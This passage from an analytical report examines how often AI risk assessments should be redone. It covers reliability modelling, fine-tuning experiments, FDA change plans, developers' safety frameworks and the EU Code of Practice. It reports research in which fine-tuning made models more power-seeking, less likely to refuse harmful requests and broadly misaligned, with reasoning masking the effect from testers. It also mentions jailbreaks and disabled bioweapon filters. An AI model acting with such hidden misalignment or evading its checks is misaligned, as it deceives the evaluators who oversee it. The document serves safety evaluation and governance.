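The model also assumes that each miss is independent of the others. In practice, a trigger may never catch some kinds of change, such as a silent adjustment to a safety filter. This does no extra damage if every triggered review examines the whole system, because the review triggered by the next visible change will also find the hidden one. If reviewers examine only the part that set off the trigger, they won't find the hidden changes until the next scheduled review. In that case, if one change in five were of this kind, the assessment would be out of date 18% of the time under the mixture, instead of 11%. Under triggers alone, it would eventually go out of date and stay that way.

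A second alarm helps less when both alarms can miss a change for the same reason. If two alarms each miss 20% of changes independently, both will miss 4%. Safety engineers account for shared causes with a beta factor, the share of failures that affect all the duplicate parts at once. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*, calculate these common failures separately from the independent ones. If a quarter of each alarm's misses had a common cause, such as an API that stopped returning the data both alarms need, both would miss about 7%.

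Failed reviews do the most damage, and the known incidents include several. Suppose each review has a 30% chance of missing whatever has changed.

| Rule, with d = 0.8 and instant reviews | Out of date, perfect reviews | Out of date, 30% of reviews fail |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar, every six months | 57% | 68% |
| Triggers alone | 20% | 44% |
| Mixture | 11% | 30% |
| Calendar with as many reviews as the mixture | 30% | 43% |

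A mixture whose reviews fail this often does no better than fixed dates with the same number of reviews, if those reviews never fail. An organisation that already has reasonable triggers may therefore gain more from better tests than from more tests. Kaio and Osaki also studied inspections that can miss a fault or raise a false alarm. In their best schedule, the first inspection comes after a relatively long wait and the later ones follow at shorter intervals, because a clean result from an imperfect inspection does not rule out a fault.

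The table is based on the assumption that a later review may find what an earlier one missed. But some faults, like Claude Code's bug with idle sessions, escape every test of a given kind. Lundteigen's description of a Norwegian method for calculating the reliability of safety systems includes a separate term for failures that no functional test can detect and only a real emergency reveals. If one material change in ten escaped every review, and each of these lasted three months before an incident exposed it, they alone would keep the assessment out of date nearly 10% of the time, however often the reviews took place.

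## How large must a change be before the old assessment stops holding?

Every event trigger needs a rule for which changes call for a new assessment. If the rule is too broad, the team reviews every bug fix, but if it is too narrow, people keep relying on an assessment that no longer describes the system. A team can base the rule on the size of the input (such as extra training compute), the kind of change (such as a new tool), or how much the system's behaviour changes in a test.

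### Size, kind and measured effect

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) combines these approaches. It is a template for developers, written as if by an imaginary company and drawing mainly on the EU's code of practice. METR does not claim that following it would keep risks acceptable. The imaginary company runs quick tests whenever effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) doubles. It also runs them after each later stage of training, before it gives the model new tools or gives more teams access, and when the model shows new abilities on benchmarks. If a change is material, the company does a full assessment.

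A developer can count compute and choose the limit before training starts, but compute is a poor guide to small updates. Fine-tuning a model with two passes through 6,000 question-and-answer pairs of 300 tokens each takes 3.6 million tokens, probably less than a millionth of what the model saw in pre-training. Kaplan fine-tuned one model repeatedly, each time on this many examples, so no limit on compute could separate the runs. On a test of self-interest, the model behaved about the same after training on correct answers, but its share of acceptable answers fell by half after training on harmful ones.

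Deployers can apply a rule based on the kind of change without measuring anything. However, a category such as "a new tool" covers both a calculator and unrestricted internet access, and any list will leave something out. Few people would have listed an instruction to keep answers short, yet Anthropic's length limit for Claude Code lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%. Someone worried about dangerous abilities would list longer reasoning, because extra thinking helps models with hard problems, but in Kaplan's experiments the worst behaviour appeared when the model did not reason at all.

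A threshold based on measured behaviour is the most direct, and outsiders can use it too, but its reliability depends on the test. Kaplan first tried a broad set of questions covering seven aspects of behaviour. Training on harmful advice moved the overall score by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while the score for self-interest fell by about 18. Rare failures also require large samples. Kaplan calculates that a tester needs about 4,000 independent answers from each version to tell a failure rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9%.

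Under METR's template, a developer updates the assessment when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification for accepting the risk no longer holds. The original assessment must list foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. The template doesn't define a material change by a single number.

Under this definition, the same update can be material for one assessment and not for another. If a developer released a model because it lacked the skill to help with a serious cyberattack, a gain in skill matters a great deal and a slight drop in refusals matters little. If the model has the skill and the developer relied on it to refuse, the reverse is true. An assessor who writes down the reasons for release at the start can derive a list of triggers from them.

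### Side effects of fine-tuning

A small update isn't safe to ignore just because its purpose is harmless. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) showed that fine-tuning on entirely benign data can weaken a model's safety training.

Kaplan's own results are consistent with this. After fine-tuning on correct medical advice, Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points. Qwen3.5-9B's fell by 31 points with reasoning off and by 9 points with reasoning on, though the 9-point drop was within the noise. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons in advance, and the test had only 35 requests, so the sizes are uncertain.

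Training on a narrow subject can also have much wider effects. According to Kaplan's description of *Training Large Language Models on Narrow Tasks Can Lead to Broad Misalignment* (2026), Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it then misbehaved on unrelated questions, for example by asserting that AI should enslave humanity. The same code had little effect when they presented it as serving an educational purpose. A reviewer who looked only at the code could not have predicted which of the two models would misbehave.

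The effect also depends on the model. Training on insecure code did relatively little to Qwen 2.5 models in that study, but other researchers found that training one of them on bad medical advice made it misaligned. So a provider can't assume that an update is safe just because a similar one did no harm elsewhere.

Outsiders may struggle to notice such updates. Kaplan used LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that all three methods tested in Chauvin and colleagues' 2025 benchmark had difficulty detecting.

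### Graded doses of harmful advice

Kaplan's main experiment measured how much harmful training a model can receive before a test detects it. The training data consisted of 6,000 medical questions, each with a correct answer and a subtly harmful one. Kaplan fine-tuned a series of models that differed only in dose, the share of harmful answers in their training data. Kaplan then compared them with a model fine-tuned only on correct answers, to separate the effect of the harmful content from that of fine-tuning itself.

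The self-interest test had 30 questions, each in six wordings. They covered, for instance, whether the model would decline an offer of more access or resources than its task needed. A second test of the same size covered whether the model would accept being stopped or modified. The third used the 35 harmful requests. Another model marked the answers and agreed with reviewers 96% of the time when an answer took a clear position.

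To find out how much scores vary when nothing has changed, Kaplan asked each version every question twice. On self-interest, the two rounds typically differed by about 3 points. The difference was statistically significant at the 5% level in 2 of 40 cases, about as many as expected by chance. Most of this noise came from the tested models and little from the model that graded them, so a tester who wants more precision should add questions before looking for a better grader.

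The table gives the change in the share of acceptable answers on self-interest, in percentage points, and the share of new medical questions that drew harmful advice.

| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest, Qwen with reasoning | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Self-interest, Qwen without reasoning | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
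| Self-interest, Llama (which has no reasoning phase) | Not tested | Not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |
| Harmful medical advice, Qwen with reasoning | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful medical advice, Qwen without reasoning | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |

With reasoning on, the default setting, the model trained on 75% harmful answers was indistinguishable from the one trained on correct advice, so a tester who used only that setting would have passed it. With reasoning off, the same weights did 30 points worse on self-interest and gave harmful medical advice 42% of the time.

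Readings of Qwen's internal activity supported the result obtained without reasoning. At the 75% dose, the reading for power-seeking and the behaviour had both moved 71% as far as at the full dose. But earlier training on correct advice had moved that reading about twice as far as the harmful content later did, without making the model more self-interested. Such readings, which API customers can't take, can therefore show that a model has changed without showing that it has become worse.

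Even a little reasoning hid most of the effect. In a separate experiment at the 75% dose, the share of acceptable answers fell by 4.4 points when the model could reason for up to 4,096 tokens, 4.7 points with a limit of 256, and 20.9 points with no reasoning. This is a further problem for any rule that judges a change in reasoning by its size, because cutting the limit by 94% made almost no difference but removing the last 256 tokens made a large one.

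Kaplan found no sign that the model reasoned its way to a bad position and then disguised it. At the 75% dose, the reasoning was acceptable about as often as the answers, although this check was coarse. One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answered directly. Another is that reasoning gives the model's original safety training a chance to take effect. The fall at the 75% dose was 23 points with no reasoning, 15 when Kaplan replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, and 5 with 256 tokens of real reasoning. The content of the reasoning seems to matter, but the dots may have helped too.

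A more obvious change had less effect on the answers. Kaplan put 100 harmful medical exchanges into the conversation before each question, as though the unmodified Qwen had written them. The model's self-interest score moved by less than a point, and it gave no harmful medical advice. But it often reasoned until it ran out of tokens, and it left 46 of 240 medical questions unanswered. That failure might not matter to a safety assessor, but it would break a deployer's product.

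The study covers two small open models, two training topics and three aspects of behaviour, all in chat. Most doses were tested with only one training run, and scores with reasoning turned on varied by up to 3 points between servers. The main experiment discarded replies that ran out of tokens, which probably hid some of the change at the 75% dose. No responsible provider would knowingly train on such data, and Kaplan did not test closed models or real provider updates, so the results don't show how often this happens in practice. It is unknown whether reasoning hides as much of the change in larger models.

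An assessment covers only the reasoning settings that the tester used. A deployer that switches reasoning off to save money should treat this as a material change until a test shows otherwise. The same applies if the provider changes the default setting.

The study also shows how to apply a threshold based on measured behaviour. If a team treats a fall of 5 points as material, it can rule out a change of that size only when the whole range of plausible values lies within 5 points of zero. At the 75% dose with reasoning on, Kaplan could rule out a change of more than about 3 points in either direction. At the 25% dose with reasoning off, the study could not rule out a fall of more than 5. With 35 harmful requests, it could reliably detect only changes of 11 to 23 points. Detecting a 5-point change would take roughly 170 to 760 requests.

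### When small updates add up

Suppose a team reassesses a system when its share of acceptable answers falls by more than 5 points, and ten updates each lower that share by 2 points. If the team compares each version with the one before, it never reassesses, even though the share falls by 20 points in total. If it compares each version with the last one it fully assessed, the third update triggers a reassessment. Changes in random directions can add up too. If each update is equally likely to raise or lower the share by 2 points, the share after ten updates differs from its starting value by more than 5 points about a third of the time.

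Compute limits have the same problem. Ten increases of 10% multiply effective compute by 2.6. A developer that measures from the last assessed model would reach a doubling at the eighth increase, but one that measures from the last release would never reach it.

Larger changes are also easier to detect. With reasoning off, Kaplan's 30 self-interest questions could reliably detect a change of about 8 points. They would detect a single 2-point fall only about 11% of the time, but would almost certainly detect the total fall of 20 points.

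Because providers retire old versions, the team should save all the answers from its last full assessment, along with the exact settings. Kaplan recommends keeping all answers so that a better judge can mark them later. That judge should then mark both the old and new answers.

METR's template also limits how far small changes can add up. The developer may shorten its assessment of a new model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For each risk, the new model must bring no new ways for harm to occur, score no higher than the reference on quick capability tests (within a negligible margin), and have no other known difference likely to increase the risk materially. The reference must itself have passed a full assessment, not just a shortened one, so the developer can't move far from a fully assessed model through a series of small steps. This rule has a gap, because models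 already on the market before 10 July 2025 can serve as references without a full assessment.

An earlier version of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, from April 2025, had a looser rule for "safely derived models", which are minor modifications of a model already assessed. The developer could skip some or all of the process if the reasons for accepting the original clearly applied to the new model. Kaplan's two models became less likely to refuse harmful requests after fine-tuning on correct medical advice, a change that might look like an obvious case for this rule. The later rule is better, but a capability test would not reveal weaker refusals, and a developer can't consider a difference it doesn't know about. Even a shortened assessment should therefore include a test of refusals.

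### Change plans approved in advance

Makers of medical AI in the United States can agree with the regulator in advance on which changes will not need a new application. They do this through a predetermined change control plan, which a December 2022 law allows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve together with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains the three parts a plan should contain, and the agency's summary of the current edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), describes the same three.

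Suppose a company sells software that looks for fractures in X-rays and wants to retrain it as new makes of scanner appear. The first part of the company's plan describes each intended change, how often the company expects to make it, and whether software or a person will carry it out. The second part sets out how the company will collect data, retrain and test the model, and release the update, with pass marks fixed in advance. The third part weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the company will reduce the risks.

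The FDA recommends that a medical device's predetermined change control plan include only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Retraining on more data of the same type or accepting the same kind of input from new equipment may qualify, but a change that takes the device beyond its intended use does not.

If the retrained model misses a pass mark, the plan no longer covers the update, and the company will probably need a new authorisation before releasing it. Breaking the plan generally violates federal law, and the FDA can seize the device or go to court. The pass mark therefore determines which changes are material, and the manufacturer can't move it when a release is due.

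The FDA also addresses the accumulation of changes. Many devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a change plan, the new device must be compared with the version the FDA authorised before any changes were made under the plan. A changed version can be used for the comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

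Deployers can use the same idea informally. The insurer from the earlier example could decide in advance to accept a new model version if it makes at most three extra mistakes on the 300 test questions and none on those about emergencies. Any other result would start a full review. Setting the rule early matters most when staff are under pressure to switch before the old model's retirement date.

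The medical approach only partly transfers. A medical device has a defined purpose, but people use a general-purpose model for far more things than any plan could list. The device manufacturer also controls its own updates, while a company that builds on an API can't promise what the provider will do. The company can plan how to test a new version, but if the provider changes the model without notice, the company can't run the test before the change takes effect.

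### Changes without an update

An assessment can also stop holding even if nobody has changed the system, because users find better prompts, connect the model to new tools or get past its safeguards. Chen and colleagues' jailbreak test of GPT-4 showed that an assessment can badly underestimate a model's risks if it leaves out a single attack.

Better tests can also change an assessment. Kaplan's 75% model had identical weights in both tests, but switching off its reasoning changed the conclusion. Anthropic changed its view of Mythos 5 after release, partly because it built an exercise that its earlier audits had lacked.

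These cases are the strongest argument for fixed review dates, which don't depend on any signal that something has changed. No changelog lists these changes, and if the deployer reruns its old regression test, it gets the same result as before. They can also build up in many small steps, made by people who have never heard of the assessment, so no single step looks like an event that should trigger a review.

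METR's imaginary developer reassesses its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. It can skip a reassessment if the model's capabilities, tendencies, and available tools and access have not changed. But it can't know that the capabilities are the same unless it has tried newer ways of eliciting them, so it has to do part of the reassessment to find out whether it can skip the rest. It can also skip one if it will release a more capable model within a month. That saves effort, but if the older model stays on sale, customers who pinned it may still be using it long after the developer has shifted its attention to the newer one.

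Supporters of event triggers can reply that most of these changes can be made into triggers too. METR's template already includes better elicitation, new uses, incidents involving similar models, and evidence that the old evaluations no longer reflect real conditions. METR's April draft also included improvements in evaluation methods. A deployer could make such triggers precise, for example by starting a review when a newly published jailbreak gets answers to more than 5% of a fixed set of forbidden questions, or when customers connect the model to a type of tool that the last assessment did not include.

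This reply works well for anything that is published or appears in the deployer's records. But somebody still has to search for new attacks and try them, probably every week or month. So there are still fixed dates, but they are for this quick search, which shows whether a longer review is necessary.

Triggers work less well for undisclosed attacks, gradual improvements that never reach the threshold, and changes nobody thought to list. A scheduled full review might catch some of these, but only if the reviewers use methods that didn't exist last time or look for problems outside the usual list. If they repeat the old tests on a pinned model, they will learn little and may gain false confidence.

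The right interval between such reviews depends on how quickly new methods make old assessments unreliable. METR gives no measurements to support its six-month interval. A developer could estimate the rate by keeping one model unchanged and testing it every few months with the latest elicitation and attack methods. Any increase in what the model could do, beyond the normal variation between runs, would come from the new methods.

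## How do AI developers' safety frameworks set the timing?

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy for finding out whether its most advanced models could help cause a catastrophe, and for deciding what to do if they could. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and eleven other companies had followed by March 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research group GovAI. The frameworks are voluntary, although some laws now impose similar duties. Each framework has to specify when the company will test again. Anthropic's is the best documented, because the company publishes every version with a list of changes, has admitted missing one of its deadlines, and has let an outside evaluator publish criticism of its reports.

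### From three months to six

Anthropic's first policy combined an event trigger with fixed dates. The company promised to run full tests whenever effective compute rose fourfold, and also every three months to detect gains from fine-tuning and better tools.

The policy also required a buffer, so Anthropic had to design its tests to give a warning while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the dangerous level. If a model only just avoided the warning, the dangerous level would be at six times its effective compute or more, and the next test would come at four times, leaving a factor of 1.5 to spare. The buffer works only if someone can predict what a model with six times the compute will be able to do. Anthropic decided that the science was not mature enough for such predictions and dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024.

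The same month, in a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended. It said the delay had improved the evaluations by giving teams time to refine their elicitation. It also admitted that some tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In response, it doubled the interval to six months. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods.

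A three-day delay does not justify adding three months to the interval, so the case for the change has to rest on the quality of the tests. With four material changes a year, the assessment was out of date 37% of the time under quarterly reviews and 57% under half-yearly ones. Quarterly reviews would have to miss 42% of changes to do as badly as perfect half-yearly ones. Anthropic thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low, which suggests that its hurried tests missed less than that. On this measure alone, it probably lost more from the longer interval than it gained. But poor elicitation can hide the same ability in every test, and time spent on better methods improves all later rounds.

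Version 2 therefore required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and similar work. Unlike a fixed review date, the compute trigger comes sooner when progress speeds up. In an example that Anthropic uses to define the pace of progress, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. A fourfold rise then takes 7.6 months, and the six-month limit comes first. If progress ran at twice that pace, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year, and a fourfold rise would take 3.8 months.

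### Risk Reports and off-cycle analyses

Anthropic rewrote the policy in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, and removed the compute multiple. The company now promises a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all its public models and the riskier internal ones, describes the safeguards, and explains whether Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. A Risk Report does not accompany every release, but a new model normally gets a system card, which describes its test results and behaviour.

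Two events can require an analysis between reports. The first is the public deployment of a model that Anthropic determines to be "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has publicly analysed. The second is when Anthropic determines that a model used inside the company could pose significantly greater risks than any model it has publicly analysed, either through misalignment in high-stakes settings or by automating research. In that case, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

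Version 3.4, in force since 8 July and still listed by Anthropic as current on 2 December, lets a Risk Report describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic's reason for the change was much like its reason in 2024, that teams could be more thorough if they did not have to work in the latest developments at short notice. The change can also lengthen the wait before a new model appears in a Risk Report. The August report had a coverage date of 15 July and the next one isn't due until 14 February 2027, so a model released on 16 July could wait about seven months, unless Anthropic judged it significantly more capable. Opus 5 came out after 15 July, so the August report did not have to cover it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, Zvi objects that a month-old coverage date would have seemed fine a year earlier but now feels like a long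 time.

Neither off-cycle rule covers an incident with a model already on sale or a failure of the safeguards. Anthropic has promised to report noteworthy departures from its stated safeguards, but generally in the next Risk Report, which can be months away. Its filters against requests for help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* identified this gap as the most serious disclosure in the August report. The February report had appeared while the filters were still off, and the August report came about four months after Anthropic closed the gap.

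### The record in 2026

Anthropic's first risk publication of the year, a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, came out on 10 February, before the new schedule existed. Under version 2, a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher would have required a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risks of misalignment. Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 did not reach that threshold, but it found the threshold increasingly hard to rule out, and the judgement more subjective than it liked. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. That promise was a sensible way to handle a doubtful trigger, because Anthropic started the work without first having to settle whether Opus 4.6 had reached the threshold.

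The first Risk Report followed in February and the second on 14 August. The second came 171 days after the rule took effect on 24 February, ten days inside the six-month limit. New models also came out without waiting for the next scheduled report. Opus 4.7, for example, reached customers on 16 April, and the system card for Mythos 5.2 is dated 9 November, nearly three months after the latest report.

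It is much harder to tell whether Anthropic kept the off-cycle rules. The company has to publish when it determines that a model is significantly more capable, but the policy doesn't require it to disclose when it decides that a model isn't. For internal models, the 30 days start from the company's own determination, not the first day of use. An outsider can check the calendar rule with a list of dates, but would need access to the company's deliberations to check the event rules.

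A report can be published on time and still be weak. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR (2026) concluded that the February report did not adequately support its finding that the risk from automated research was very low. When METR published the review in May, it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. Similarly, when METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report in March, Anthropic had already prepared a new version. Outside review was in effect a trigger for reassessment, although the policy does not list it as one.

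This trigger is slow. METR published its review of the August report on 5 November, 83 days after the report and 113 days after the coverage date. The system card for a newer model came out four days later.

The August report also raised Anthropic's rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) attributes a change of this size to the intrusions during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had found the first three intrusions by 24 July and published the revised rating within three weeks. This timing was partly luck, because if Anthropic had found them in early September, the policy would have allowed it to delay publishing the new rating until February.

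### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Two other leading developers also began with compute multiples. OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled and after any major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a doubling takes 3.8 months and a sixfold rise takes 9.8 months. Companies worried about much the same dangers thus chose intervals that differed by a factor of more than 2.5, and none published measurements to justify its number.

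OpenAI and Google DeepMind both dropped the multiples in 2025. OpenAI's April 2025 edition instead lists the kinds of deployment that call for an assessment, including every new frontier model for outside use, agents that substantially advance what AI can do, and important changes in how customers can use an existing model. Google DeepMind's September 2025 edition relies on early-warning tests. Each test has an alert level low enough that the company should notice a dangerous capability approaching before the next round, and the company can test more often if progress speeds up. This is the same idea as Anthropic's old buffer, but without a fixed number.

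| Framework | Trigger | Interval | Who decides | What the company publishes | Do changes after release count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2 (October 2024) | Fourfold rise in effective compute | Six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar gains | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Overviews of its capability and safeguards reports | Yes, once six months of them have accumulated |
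| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | A public model that is significantly more capable, or an internal one that is significantly riskier | Risk Report every three to six months | The same two officers; also the board and an independent trust if the case relies heavily on comparison with competitors | Redacted Risk Reports, off-cycle analyses and system cards | In the next Risk Report; seldom sooner |
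| OpenAI (April 2025) | New frontier model, major new agent or significant change in deployment | None in months | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Test results with major releases | Yes, if the earlier assessment no longer reasonably applies |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | New frontier model, or a later version with meaningful new capabilities | Regular, with no stated number of months | Internal governance councils | Model cards, and separate safety reports for some leading models | Yes, if they bring a material gain in performance |

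In their early frameworks, neither Meta (February 2025) nor xAI (August 2025) tied retesting to a fixed number of months. Meta started from a list of catastrophic outcomes and considered whether a model would provide the missing step towards one of them. xAI set pass marks that are easy to apply again after an update, such as answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about dangerous subjects. Anyone relying on these rules should check for a newer edition first, since Anthropic alone issued five editions of its framework between February and July 2026.

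All of these frameworks address catastrophic risk, so their triggers leave out most of what can change behind an API. The triggers cover new models, large gains in capability and new forms of access. A change in numerical precision, routing or a system prompt would not normally trigger a reassessment, even if it made the insurer's assistant useless. The insurer therefore can't treat a provider's Risk Report, even one published on time, as evidence that the service it tested is still the same.

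### What a compute trigger misses

The usual objection to compute triggers is that they measure what goes into a model rather than what it can do. Much recent progress comes from later training, tools, and letting a model reason for longer before it answers. Longer reasoning needs no further training compute, so a provider could make an existing model considerably better at breaking into networks by raising its default reasoning effort, without setting off a trigger based on training compute.

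Early versions of Anthropic's safety framework combined a compute trigger with a time limit, which was meant to cover gains that the compute measure didn't reflect. This mixed policy was reasonable, but it assumed that such gains accumulate slowly. One round of training can also produce a sudden gain in a single skill, and six months is a long time to wait before testing for it.

*Effective* compute accounts for better training methods, but to measure how much those methods add, the developer has to compare the models' performance, usually on general benchmarks. The figure therefore can't simply be counted in advance, and a model can improve far more at one dangerous task than it does on average.

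The objection is a good reason not to use a compute multiple as the only trigger. But unlike its replacements, a compute multiple commits the developer to a number beforehand, and an auditor with access to the training records can check whether the developer kept to it. When Anthropic replaced "fourfold" with "significantly more capable", it tied the trigger more closely to the risk but left more room for argument about whether the trigger had been met.

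### The developer as judge

Nobody has defined how large an advance has to be to count as significant. The August report covered an unreleased model, Model 2, that Anthropic's staff were using heavily. On a test of how well a model could substitute for the company's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for the older Mythos Preview, according to Zvi. Anthropic called Model 2 a noticeable improvement but a smaller leap than Mythos Preview had been, SC Media reports. People could honestly disagree about whether these figures show a significant advance. Mythos 5 also scored lower than its predecessor, so a rule based on this test alone would have had problems too.

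The baseline for comparison can also move. Anthropic compares a new model with every model whose risks it has publicly analysed, including in a system card. If every release brings such a card, the baseline rises each time, and a series of modest improvements might never trigger an off-cycle analysis. The fixed date for the next Risk Report limits the harm, because that report has to cover all the public models together. The system cards also contain some risk analysis.

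Anthropic also decides where its thresholds lie. Version 3.0 defined the threshold for automated research as compressing two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that this meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. Version 3.4 excluded cases where AI tools greatly speed up research but overall progress stays level or slows. Anthropic admits that the threshold has been difficult to put into practice. It logged all these changes publicly, but the last one took effect a week before the coverage date of the report in which Anthropic had to apply it.

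That report put the acceleration below the threshold, which is a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold. Because the estimate is so close to the threshold, the date of the trigger depends on how someone interprets an uncertain trend.

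Zinner follows what happened next through three versions of Anthropic's prospectus for investors. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic had said that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because either an observed or an expected doubling in the pace of progress can meet the threshold.

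Letting a forecast start the process is a good idea in principle, because faster progress shows up in benchmarks only after the research behind it is finished, and a trigger that waits for them will always be late. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen, and Anthropic did not name the future models it had in mind, give dates, or state how much acceleration it expected. METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

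It is also unclear whether the announcement triggered any of the policy's requirements. The policy requires outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses this threshold. An expectation about future models may not make any present model highly capable. The 30-day rule likewise refers to a model in internal use, so it may not apply either. If the determination did start the 30-day period, Anthropic's analysis would be due by 10 December 2026. Zinner found that the company was still "evaluating the implications" and had promised further reports.

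Williams and Freund make the general criticism that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses its own redactions. They also give the best reply. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still presented the policy as a promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore oblige the company to adopt very expensive protections or even to stop, which gave it a reason not to declare. Under version 3, a declaration has much milder consequences for the company. The announcement in November is some evidence that this change works, since Anthropic declared a threshold met when it could have gone on arguing that the figure was just below two. The drawback is that an earlier declaration achieves less if it requires the company to do less.

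The policy's other safeguards help with the quality of reports more than their timing. At least 200 employees see each Risk Report without redactions, and staff can report violations anonymously. The independent trust that oversees Anthropic can request an outside review. About once a year, a third party checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but does not examine the substance. The third party could confirm that a report came out within six months, but would have no mandate to decide that Anthropic should have called a model significantly more capable in May.

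Outside evaluators working inside the company could do more about timing, because they could see when staff start using a new internal model and when somebody first suggests that it crosses a threshold. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive writes that the company has committed to such evaluators, with access like that of employees, and has begun working with them. To answer the criticism, though, the evaluators would need to be free to publish the dates of both events, and METR's experience with redactions shows that access alone doesn't guarantee that freedom.

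On 30 November, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. While the pause lasts, public deployment will rarely trigger an off-cycle analysis, so internal models may matter more. What the public learns between scheduled reports will then depend mainly on the 30-day rule, and therefore on when Anthropic decides that a model it is already using is significantly riskier than the last one it described.

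## What timing do laws and official codes require?

Laws and official codes can dictate some of these decisions to developers. But like customers, the officials who enforce them can't see what has changed behind the API. They can set dates, which are easy to check, or name events and rely on the developer to notice and report them. The European Union uses both dates and events. In the United States, Colorado and the federal bank supervisors had adopted rules with a yearly check, and both replaced those rules in 2026.

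### The EU Code of Practice

Under the EU's AI Act, companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks or help with biological weapons. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025 and by default covers any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Act doesn't specify how often companies must do these assessments. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice to fill in such details. According to CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, EU regulators presume that a company following the Code complies with the Act. When CSET wrote, also in July 2025, OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Anthropic had voiced support and Meta had refused to sign. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission could begin fining providers of such models in August 2026.

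The timing rules are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, whose lead drafters expected it to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. A company that signs must have a safety framework. For each model, it must also send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, a Model Report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable.

| Measure | Task | Events that start it | Time limit |
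|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Light tests, such as automated ones | Trigger points that the provider chooses, based for example on time, training compute, development stage, user access, computation per answer or tools | None set |
| 1.2 | Full risk assessment | Release of the model; either of the conditions in Measure 7.6 | Before release |
| 1.3 | Review of the framework | Reasonable grounds to believe that the framework, or the company's compliance with it, is or will be materially undermined | Every 12 months at the latest |
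| 3.5 | Monitoring after release | None needed | Continuous until the model's retirement |
| 7.6, first condition | Updated Model Report, with a full assessment | Reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the case for accepting the risk | A "reasonable" time; before release if the provider is changing the model deliberately |
| 7.6, second condition | The same | None needed | Every six months for the company's most capable models, with three exceptions |

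The light tests don't have to meet the quality standards of a full assessment. The provider may base its trigger points on dates, events or both, but must justify them in its framework. If a light test, the monitoring or an incident gives cause for concern, the provider must widen the assessment or carry out a full one. This is the mixed policy in which the results of light tests determine when to run full assessments.

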